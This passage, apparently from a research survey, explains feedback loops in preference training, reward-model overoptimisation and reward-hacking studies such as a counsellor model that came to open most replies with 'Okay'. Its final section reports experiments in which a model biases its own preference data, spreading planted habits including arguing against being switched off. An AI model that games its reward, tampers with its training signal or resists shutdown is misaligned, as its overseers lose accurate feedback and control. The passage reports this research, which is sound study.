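The gain is proportional to the variance because selection can only work on differences. If all outputs earn the same reward, people's choices change nothing. Biologists have a counterpart in Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which ties the rise in average fitness to its variance. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

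$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward within the initial policy's reach. The theorem is about exp(reward), but when rewards differ only slightly, the average reward itself also rises by about its own variance at large K. If a chatty reply earns 0.1 and a formal one 0, the variance starts at 0.0025, and the first round raises the average from 0.05 to 0.0525. By round 50 the variance is below 0.0001 and progress has almost stopped.

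The variance must fall to zero because each round raises the average of exp(reward) by at least a fixed fraction of the variance, and that average can never exceed e^{r_*}. If the variance stayed above some positive level, the average would eventually exceed that limit. The loop therefore ends with only top-reward outputs, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If people like two top replies exactly equally, both remain, while any reply they like even slightly less disappears.

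Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected.

In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. This reward did not explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more and more uneven. Similarly, if a chat developer keeps the conversations that people rate as clearest, the mix of subjects could become more uneven, since some subjects are easier to explain clearly.

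### Mixing reference data back in

Suppose a share s of each round's training data is curated and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution. Then, whichever outputs people choose, each kind of output's share of the training data is at least (1 − s) times its share of the reference data.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two further results for a loop that starts at the reference distribution. The average of exp(reward) stays above its starting value, by at least an amount proportional to the variance in the reference data. The KL divergence from the reference also stays bounded:

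$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}\qquad\text{if } s<\frac{1}{K}$$

This resembles the trade-off in RLHF, but the condition is strict. With four candidates, fewer than a quarter of the training examples can be curated, and with a hundred, fewer than 1%. Most training on self-generated dialogue would break this condition, so only the lower bound would still apply.

In the chatty-and-formal example at large K, the chatty share settles at 52.5% if reference data, split evenly between the styles, make up half of each round's data. It settles at 69% with 10% reference data and at 95% with 1%.

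When only the preferred outputs are kept, preserving diversity depends on the share of reference data in each round, whereas Gilestro's rule for random loss depends on the number of conversations. With a reward gap of 0.1, the formal style would fall from 50% to under 10% even with 2,000 fresh human conversations in a round of 100,000, which was enough to preserve overall diversity against random loss. Collecting ten times as much human and model-generated data would not help, because the human share would still be 2%.

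In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues also tried a mixture of two-thirds real pictures and one-third curated ones, using the classifier's confidence as the reward. The class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Tastes that follow the model

So far people's tastes have stayed fixed. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption, citing experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted the opinions of the people who used them. They describe each output by a list of features of length one, φ(x), and people's current taste by another list, w_t. The reward is the match between the two, ⟨w_t, φ(x)⟩. After each round, taste moves a fraction α of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

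$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,w_t+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]$$

Suppose customers like accurate and soothing replies equally, and the policy writes each half the time. Then one batch happens to contain a few more soothing replies. Customers get slightly more used to them and pick them slightly more often, so the next policy writes more of them. A few extra accurate replies in that batch would have shifted the policy toward accurate replies instead.

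Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, training can end with any one output being all the model produces and exactly what people have come to want. If people's tastes were fixed, the remaining output would be the one they liked best at the start, but when tastes change, an early advantage can be enough for an output to win. The average reward can't be used to detect this, because it reaches its maximum in every one of these end states.

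There is weaker evidence that a loop would reach such a state. The convergence theorem covers only loops that start close to it. If the outputs share no features, the theorem applies only if the model already produces the output it converges to more than seven-eighths of the time.

In the main experiment, again on CIFAR-10, about 10% of the image model's outputs were airplanes at the start. When the simulated users initially wanted airplanes, that share passed 95% within 20 rounds, and when they wanted cats, cats came to dominate instead. Because α was only 0.01, the users' tastes barely moved in 20 rounds, so the result mainly shows that different fixed tastes lead to different dominant classes. When the researchers raised α to 0.3, the users' taste first spread out over all the classes in the model's output, and it took longer for one class to dominate.

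Reference data change the outcome here too. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of reference data, the model and the users' tastes settle at a single stable point from any start. The paper has a setting for how sharply people choose, and at a value of 1 the proof requires more than 99.7% reference data. In practice, less was enough. At a much sharper setting of 5, 90% real pictures kept the classes close to even whether the users started out wanting airplanes or cats. With 50% real pictures, airplanes still settled at around half of the output, five times their share in the real data.

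A developer can choose which reference data to add. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output, and assumed that pictures of them were expensive. An even mixture of all ten classes failed when it made up 50% of the training data and succeeded at 80%. A mixture made almost entirely of the four protected classes succeeded at 33% and cost about a third less than the even mixture that worked.

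The floor explains this result, since each protected class made up 24% of the reference data, and 24% of 33% is 8%. But the reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes had no floor. A developer who builds reference data this way has to know in advance what could go missing.

Wei and colleagues also ran the loop on text, using news articles in four categories, and report that the results agreed with the theory. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

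### People who want different things

A single reward treats everyone as having the same taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let each choice follow one of two rewards, r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. At large K the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

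Suppose 30% of customers strongly prefer accurate replies and 70% strongly prefer soothing ones. Several hundred candidates will nearly always include at least one accurate reply, and the 30% will choose it. So about 30% of the kept replies are accurate, even if the policy had almost stopped producing them. In the formula, when a group's preferred kind of reply is rare, the group's average reward is low, and dividing by that low average gives those replies a large boost.

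Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two groups' tastes differ enough, the policy keeps producing both kinds of reply, in shares close to q and 1 − q. They also show that these shares solve a weighted Nash bargaining problem, a standard model of fair compromise that maximises the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's weight. Replies that neither group favours still disappear.

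The protection depends on having many candidates. With K = 2, the 30% can pick an accurate reply only if at least one of the two is accurate. Starting from an even split, the accurate share falls to 40%, then 30%, then 22%, and is below 1% after ten rounds. In general, a minority's favourite survives only if the minority makes more than 1/K of the choices, however strong its taste. Preference pairs have two candidates, so the minority would need to make more than half the choices, which is impossible.

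Tastes also have to be strong for both kinds of reply to remain. If each group prefers its own favourite by a gap g, then under the large-K formula both kinds remain only while the larger group's share is below σ(g). That limit is 88% for a gap of 2 and 52.5% for a gap of 0.1, so with the smaller gap a 55–45 split ends with a single kind of reply. If a developer trains one reward model on everybody's choices, even strong tastes don't preserve both kinds, because the majority's favourite wins under a single score.

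The CIFAR-10 results did not fit the theorem neatly. Falahati and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the pictures were spread over the ten classes. Entropy is 0 when all the pictures are in one class and 2.3 when they are spread evenly. It was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally common preferences, and 1.69 with five. With a 30–70 split between two preferences, though, it was only 0.04. Keeping both favourites in those proportions would have given 0.61, so the minority's favourite seems to have almost disappeared.

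Their two text experiments are closer to chat. In one, a GPT-2-style model with six layers (roughly 30 million parameters) trained for 20 rounds under two conflicting targets for text length. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained. However, the training pool started with 1,000 human-written sequences and grew each round, so the older data may have helped preserve that variety.

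The other experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 replies to prompts from a public dataset, and selection among them was simulated using a helpfulness score, a safety score, or one of the two chosen at random. Selecting only for helpfulness made the replies less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Choosing between the two scores at random kept both competitive.

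Alternating between the two scores also preserved more varied wording. About 60% of two-word sequences in the output were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when either score was used alone. Perplexity on held-out text still rose by about 6, compared with 8 to 9 for the single scores, so alternating slowed this model's decline but did not stop it.

### Several models at once

Developers also train on text that other companies' models generated and other people curated. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (*When and How Human Curation Backfires*, 2026) studied two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output. With enough real data in every round, the two models still settle at one stable point. But adding curated data for one model can lower that model's average reward, which cannot happen in Ferbach and colleagues' loop.

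The smallest example in the paper has a captioning model and an image model, each described by two numbers. Users of the captioning model care only about its first number. Curated captions raise that number and lower the second. But the image model then learns from the captions, the captioning model learns from the images, and at the point where both would stop changing, the first number has fallen.

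With the paper's coefficients, the loop would never reach that point, because part of any deviation from it grows 1.6-fold with each pass. With some other coefficients, the loop settles and still shows the reversal, so the effect is possible, but the example doesn't show that it is common.

An experiment with CIFAR-10 images gives a simpler reason for such a reversal. Zhang and colleagues trained two image models, one whose simulated users preferred warm colours and one whose simulated users preferred cool colours. They raised the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This helped the warm model as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above that level, the extra curated data lowered the warm model's reward, because much of what the developer counted as curated data came from a model whose users preferred cool colours.

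In the text experiment, one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to summarise long articles, while another learned to paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on data from the other, with no real text. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, so the reversal did not appear. Each model did get higher rewards on the kind of text the other usually handled.

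## Why do reward-model scores keep rising while the replies get worse?

In Ferbach and colleagues' curation loop, people choose among the outputs, so a rising reward means that people like the outputs more. Most chat-model developers replace these people with a reward model. Its scores are estimates based on a limited number of preference pairs, and a policy can raise its scores by producing better replies or by producing replies that the reward model overrates.

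### How one rare mistake takes over

Suppose the support assistant has three possible replies to the customer with two charges. It writes the accurate reply 60% of the time and the soothing one 39.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% of the time, it writes a long reply with bold headings, a checklist and an invented case number. The true quality of these replies is 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third an 8, because headings and checklists usually came with good replies in its training data. Only about 0.2% of random preference pairs would contain this kind of reply, so the reward model still looks excellent on a test with fresh replies from the same policy, even if it misranks every such pair.

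RLHF multiplies each reply's probability by exp(score/β), so a smaller β means harder optimisation:

| β | Share of the third reply | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.1% | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.86 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 35% | 3.98 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 7.98 | 0.01 |

A little optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from soothing replies to accurate ones. With more optimisation, the reward model's one large error outweighs everything it gets right.

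Ordinary random errors would not cause this reversal. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality q of a reply with score s:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Here q̄ and s̄ are the averages. If quality and noise have equal variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average. The other point is noise, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves towards high-scoring replies unlike those in the preference data.

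### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring this with people would require new human ratings at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

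The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting policy. The constant a sets how much each unit of distance gains before errors build up, and b sets how quickly the errors reduce that gain. Both constants differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning (RL). Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

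The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. They are more cautious about the RL formula, which cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they held up better under optimisation. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy started out better and gained less from training.

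DPO has no separate reward model, but reply quality shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the RL formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop the decline.

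How far can a developer safely optimise with a given number of preference pairs? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simple model in which the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which a fraction p suits any given prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so the most it can do is choose the best of about 2pM known replies. A limit of K on the KL divergence also restricts how selective the policy can be. Together these give

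$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log(2pM) cannot bring further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by only log 10, or about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), although log M itself fitted almost as well (0.990). Over that range, the square root of log M grows by only 40%.

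They selected and reweighted sampled replies instead of training a policy, so the limit is untested in policy training, where it matters most. Their theory also leaves out most of a reward model's generalisation. A real reward model can score a reply it has never seen by its resemblance to others. This makes it much more useful than the theory implies, but it is also how the checklist reply got a score of 8.

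All these experiments also treat the gold model or GPT-4 as correct. If the raters believe a false promise of a refund, the gold score still rises after quality has started to fall.

### Length, bold type and exclamation marks

A policy is most likely to exploit features that are easy to produce and usually accompany good replies. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) studied five of them: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question.

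In one example, a person asks why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text credits an invented "autumn hormone", while a short, plain answer is correct. FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means a 50.4% chance that people prefer the false answer, which is close to even. But a developer who builds preference pairs by marking the higher-scoring reply as chosen would record the false answer as a clear winner.

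On a standard test of reward models, FsfairX picked the better reply 95% of the time when that reply was the longer of the two, and 78% of the time when it was the shorter. Some of this bias toward longer replies may come from the preference pairs in its training data.

The simplest fix is to subtract a small amount from the score for every character. This raised FsfairX's accuracy to 85% when the better reply was shorter, but lowered it to 93% when the better reply was longer. Shinoda and colleagues then used the scores to build preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them with DPO. The length penalty made the model's replies about a fifth shorter. The model's win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 38% to 44% after a statistical correction for length, but fell from 50% to 47% without the correction. The penalty also applies to replies that are long because the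 question needs a long answer.

Their own method finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks each feature, under 2% of the total, and holds each neuron at its median value. With FsfairX, this raised both win rates by about 1.5 points. But the replies were almost as long as before, and accuracy when the better reply was shorter only rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, so most of the length bias seems to remain. A developer also has to list the features in advance, and a policy in training may learn to exploit one that isn't on the list.

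### The counsellor that began with "Okay"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) followed this process in a dialogue model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a private set of 10,000 samples from anonymised conversations with real people. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. In each of 200 training steps, the model being trained wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and the update made replies more likely if they scored above the average for their conversation.

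They measured quality separately with a benchmark called MindEval. One language model plays 50 different patients in ten-turn conversations, and another grades the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The grade rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising.

The replies became longer and more alike. On 1,000 conversations outside the training data, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In one example, a patient worried about a sick grandfather writes that all they can do is pray. The trained counsellor opens with "Okay, I hear you", calls prayer a meaningful way to deal with stress, repeats the patient's worries, and ends by asking whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. No single part of this reply is bad, but the conversation becomes formulaic when every reply has the same structure.

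The grades are consistent with this explanation. About half of the decline from the peak came from one of the five criteria, which covers natural phrasing, repetition and formulaic structure. The counsellor's grade on that criterion fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while its grade for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Baldo and colleagues found the same pattern in short stories, using a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. The benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. So reward hacking also reduced variety here, much faster than random sampling would.

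The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The model writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these notes that named the internet forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Developers sometimes read such reasoning to check what a model is doing, and it becomes less informative if it turns into boilerplate.

### Penalties written during training

The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties as bad habits appear. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring replies share, and describes it precisely enough for someone to check it in a single reply. The flaw has to appear in replies to at least two different conversations, and a second pass discards any penalty that repeats an existing one. A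 smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list, and the policy trains on

$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more.

In the counselling run, GLM 5.2 wrote twenty penalties. One from step 37 covers asking several questions at once, and one from step 47 covers filler openings such as "Okay, so". Later ones cover giving the patient two options to choose from and breaking up sentences with dashes. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at first, as they had without penalties, then declined once a penalty explicitly covered them. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

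GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmark, so the researchers had two other models grade the same conversations:

| Grading model | Reward model alone: peak | Step 200 | With penalties: peak | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

All three agree that the penalties raised the peak and prevented most of the later fall. The higher peak matters because a developer could have avoided the fall in the first run just by stopping early. Late in training, the reward model's score averaged 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without them, so the better counsellor had the lower score.

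This is good evidence that the method works on these benchmarks, but it comes from one run of each kind, and no psychologist rated the results. The instructions to GLM 5.2 listed formulaic openers, stacked questions and templated structure as typical flaws, and the benchmark criterion that improved most measures something similar. Still, the run with penalties ended ahead on all five criteria, including clinical accuracy.

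All the new information about what makes a good reply came from GLM 5.2 rather than from people. Several of the penalties discourage the counsellor from explaining why an exercise works, but some of the psychologists who labelled the original pairs may have preferred those explanations. The method cannot distinguish the psychologists' preferences from the reward model's errors.

### Longer conversations and a retrained reward model

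Perhaps the reward model did not penalize "Okay" because the policy wrote only one reply per conversation, so the reward model's input never included the repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy write up to four replies per conversation, with another language model playing the patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones included in its input, and the policy trained on the average score.

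Even when the reward model could see the earlier replies, the benchmark grade rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. The policy also picked up some of the same habits, including stacked questions and menus of options. Access to the earlier replies evidently wasn't enough here, since a reward model penalizes repetition only if it learned to from its training pairs. Penalties kept the benchmark grade high in this setting too.

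They also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies the policy wrote during training. In each pair, both replies answered the same conversation. The chosen reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training samples, trained a new reward model, and restarted policy training.

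The benchmark grade again rose and then fell. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the old ones. The new list of fifteen includes extremely short sign-offs such as "Night." and telling patients that their own observations are "really useful". But it also includes stacked questions, menus of options and long restatements of what the patient just said, all of which were on the first list. The extra pairs apparently failed to remove some of the known errors.

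A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On held-out pairs, the old reward model was right 78.5% of the time and the new one 78.6%. Shinoda and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The most accurate reward model on their benchmarks, which had 70 billion parameters, did not produce the best policies. These tests measure accuracy on replies collected beforehand, but training leads the policy to produce different ones.

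### What a KL limit cannot see

The KL penalty is the usual protection against reward hacking, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, without changing its gold score at any given distance from that point. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Stopping training early is useful, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score doesn't show when reply quality peaks, so the developer needs another measure of quality.

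KL divergence also counts every change in the same way, whether it helps or not. Suppose 1% of replies begin with "Okay" before training and 60% afterwards, and nothing else changes. The KL divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.01}+0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.99}\approx 2.1$$

Best-of-N sampling with N = 21 has the same divergence from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 2.1. A limit of 2.1 therefore allows either a useless habit or a careful choice among 21 replies, and which one the policy learns depends on the reward model. The counselling run already had a KL term in its training loss, at its default setting, and the habit still spread.

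The penalty in RLHF also covers only the replies. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, trained language models on mathematics problems and tracked the probability the models assigned to the problems themselves. The KL divergence on the answers stayed low and nearly flat, while the divergence on the problems rose steadily. When they penalised divergence on the problems instead of on the answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 27% to 34%. A program checked the answers, so this was not reward hacking, but it shows that a model can change considerably while the KL divergence on its replies barely changes.

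### Fresh labels from people

If the reward model is accurate only near the replies it has seen, the developer can collect new comparisons as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would be worth if their RL formula held. Suppose the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Every round then gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

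$$R_k(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Four rounds would gain 2.4 times as much as a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. The extra gain comes entirely from reducing the damage that b describes. The part of the problem caused by random noise in the scores remains, because a new reward model has noise too.

Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation. It assumes that each new reward model is as good for the new policy as the first one was for the old, and that the distances can be added together. It also can't hold for every k, because ever shorter rounds would then give unlimited gains.

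*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for collecting choices between replies, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 choices. The first schedule collected all the choices on replies from the starting policy. The second collected 25,600 choices at a time on replies from the latest policy, then retrained the reward model on every choice so far and trained the policy again from its starting weights. This keeps the early comparisons in the data but requires repeating the whole training about eight times. The third schedule, online training, updated both models slightly after every 64 choices.

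Fresh preference labels alone don't guarantee stable training. Online training supplies them throughout, which should help keep the reward model up to date, but Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches, meaning that the policy's win rate against the starting model collapses. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both gave a worse final result.

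A very small change, the "affirmative nudge", stopped online training from collapsing and worked better than either of the other fixes. In the researchers' method, the signal for a reply is the predicted chance that it beats its rival, minus one half. If the better reply has a 70% chance of winning, the update pushes it up and the other reply down, each with a strength of 0.2. The researchers add a small positive number to both signals. If that number is 0.05, the strengths become 0.25 up and 0.15 down.

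The paper does not explain why. One possibility is that lowering a reply's probability doesn't determine which other replies become more likely, and over many batches some of that probability goes to bad ones. The nudge would counteract this by slightly favouring whatever the policy already writes. If so, the collapse came more from the update rule than from an outdated reward model, but no experiment in the paper separates the two causes.

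The largest reduction in the number of choices needed came from selecting which replies to compare. The researchers added 100 small networks to the reward model. For each prompt, they generated sixteen replies and asked for a choice between the two on which the networks' outputs differed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the results of the first schedule with 200,000. The researchers also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

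In principle, all the new information in these schedules comes from people who compare the policy's latest replies. In this experiment, it came from a simulator, a larger reward model that Google DeepMind had trained on real human feedback. The simulator's judgments don't vary with fatigue or changing taste, and they also determined the final win rates. Real raters would give noisier labels, and a policy could learn to mislead them in ways a simulator wouldn't reveal.

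### Updating the reward model without new labels

Because fresh human labels are slow and expensive to collect, some researchers try to keep the reward model current without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a conversation. They found that these states are more alike for two replies with the same human preference label than for two with different labels, so the states contain information relevant to quality. An extra component combines the states with what the reward model itself computes from the reply, and this component's influence grows during training.

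After each policy update, their method also adjusts this component and the final scoring layer. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies as a new preference pair. On a chat benchmark, this raised the policy's win rate by 5 to 8 points over the same training with an ordinary reward model.

The method adds no new information about human preferences. If the reward model gives the soothing reply 3 and the accurate one 2, the new pair marks the soothing reply as chosen, and the update can widen the gap. Another term in the loss spreads out the scores when the replies to a prompt score almost the same, which could turn a near-tie like the one about autumn leaves into a confident mistake. The gains suggest that the hidden states help the reward model apply what it learned from the original labels, but nothing in the method would correct errors in those labels.

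*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that updates the reward model and the policy together. A second output of the reward model predicts the current policy's average score on a prompt. SAVE treats replies that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. It ignores replies near the average early in training, then gradually includes them. It trains the reward model to separate the good and bad examples further, and the policy continues training with the updated scores.

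The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with it also did somewhat better. A model can therefore learn a little from its own confident labels, probably because most of them are right. Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that a policy trained to get high scores naturally finds the replies that the reward model scores wrongly. But the reward model labels those replies itself, so the labels don't correct its errors. Filtering out the uncertain cases doesn't help with the checklist reply, because it scored far above everything else.

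Another approach reuses a small amount of human writing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two replies and write a critique of each. Many models pick the better reply for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where its choice was correct. So the researchers also rewarded their model when its main points matched those in a person's critique of the same two replies.

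Few datasets contain human critiques, so they trained a second scorer to predict this reward on pairs that had only a preference label. They kept updating the scorer during training because the machine-written critiques kept changing. The human critiques stayed the same, but comparing them with each new machine-written critique gave the scorer another example tied to a human opinion. The results with human critiques for only part of the data were comparable to those with human critiques for all of it.

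The model in this experiment was a judge. A chat assistant would be harder to train this way because two good counsellors might answer the same patient quite differently, whereas two people comparing the same pair of replies often object to the same flaw.

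## Can a model bias the preference data drawn from its own replies?

An ordinary preference pair records which reply won but, unlike a written critique, doesn't give the reason. The missing reason matters most when the policy generated both replies, because the policy's tendencies then determine what the winning replies have in common.

Suppose the support assistant recommends the premium plan in every reply that explains the bank hold correctly, and in no others. The raters don't care about the plan. They choose the correct explanation, so every chosen reply recommends the plan and no rejected reply does.

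### What the labels cannot separate

Let q be 1 for a correct explanation and 0 otherwise, let h be 1 for a reply with the advert and 0 otherwise, and let the reward model's score be r = aq + bh. In every pair, the correct reply has the advert and the wrong one doesn't, so the correct reply scores a + b higher. If it wins 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a + b = log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The model fits the data equally well whether the 2.9 comes entirely from a, entirely from b, or equally from both. If a and b are equal, a wrong explanation with the advert scores the same as a correct one without it.

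The link is rarely this perfect, and a developer might expect a large dataset to separate the two features. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why it may not. For a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of features, and for small score gaps, they show that DPO settles where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

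Here θ̃ lists the weights that training adds to the reference model's, μ is the average difference in each feature between chosen and rejected replies, and Σ is the average of the products of those differences. Both averages are taken over the whole source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from it makes our estimates of them more precise but doesn't remove an unwanted weight.

A small example shows where such a weight comes from. In half the pairs, the better reply is 2 points better and neither reply has an advert. In the other half, the better reply is only 1 point better, but it alone has an advert. If the better reply wins equally often in both halves, the two score gaps must be equal. With a as the weight on each point of quality and b as the weight on the advert, 2a = a + b, so b = a and the advert adds as much to the score as one point of quality.

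The example depends on the better reply winning equally often in both halves. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the smaller quality difference would produce closer votes, and with enough pairs b would come out as zero. When an LLM judge picks the slightly better reply nearly every time, its votes no longer reflect the size of the difference.

### A model that kept mentioning AI

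Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested how far a bias can spread this way. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model so that its better replies tended to contain the word "AI". The model then wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The top and bottom replies to each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data.

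To check the ranking, 20 people picked the best and worst of four replies for 50 prompts each, which gave 993 usable pairs.

| Which reply contained "AI" | GPT-4.1's pairs | People's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| only the chosen one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When exactly one of the two replies contained the word, GPT-4.1 chose that reply 99.7% of the time, and people chose it about 96% of the time.

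When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the one with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs.

Hahm and colleagues then trained the starting model separately with RLHF and DPO. With both methods, the share of replies containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. GPT-4.1 also increasingly preferred the new replies to the starting model's, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen steady improvement. However, the RLHF run used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), and a stronger one might have kept the share below 100%.

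The word "AI" is harmless, but Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including promoting Coca-Cola, claiming that ordinary people are morally superior to elites, and arguing against being switched off. Best-of-N made all nine more common.

### The arithmetic of best-of-N

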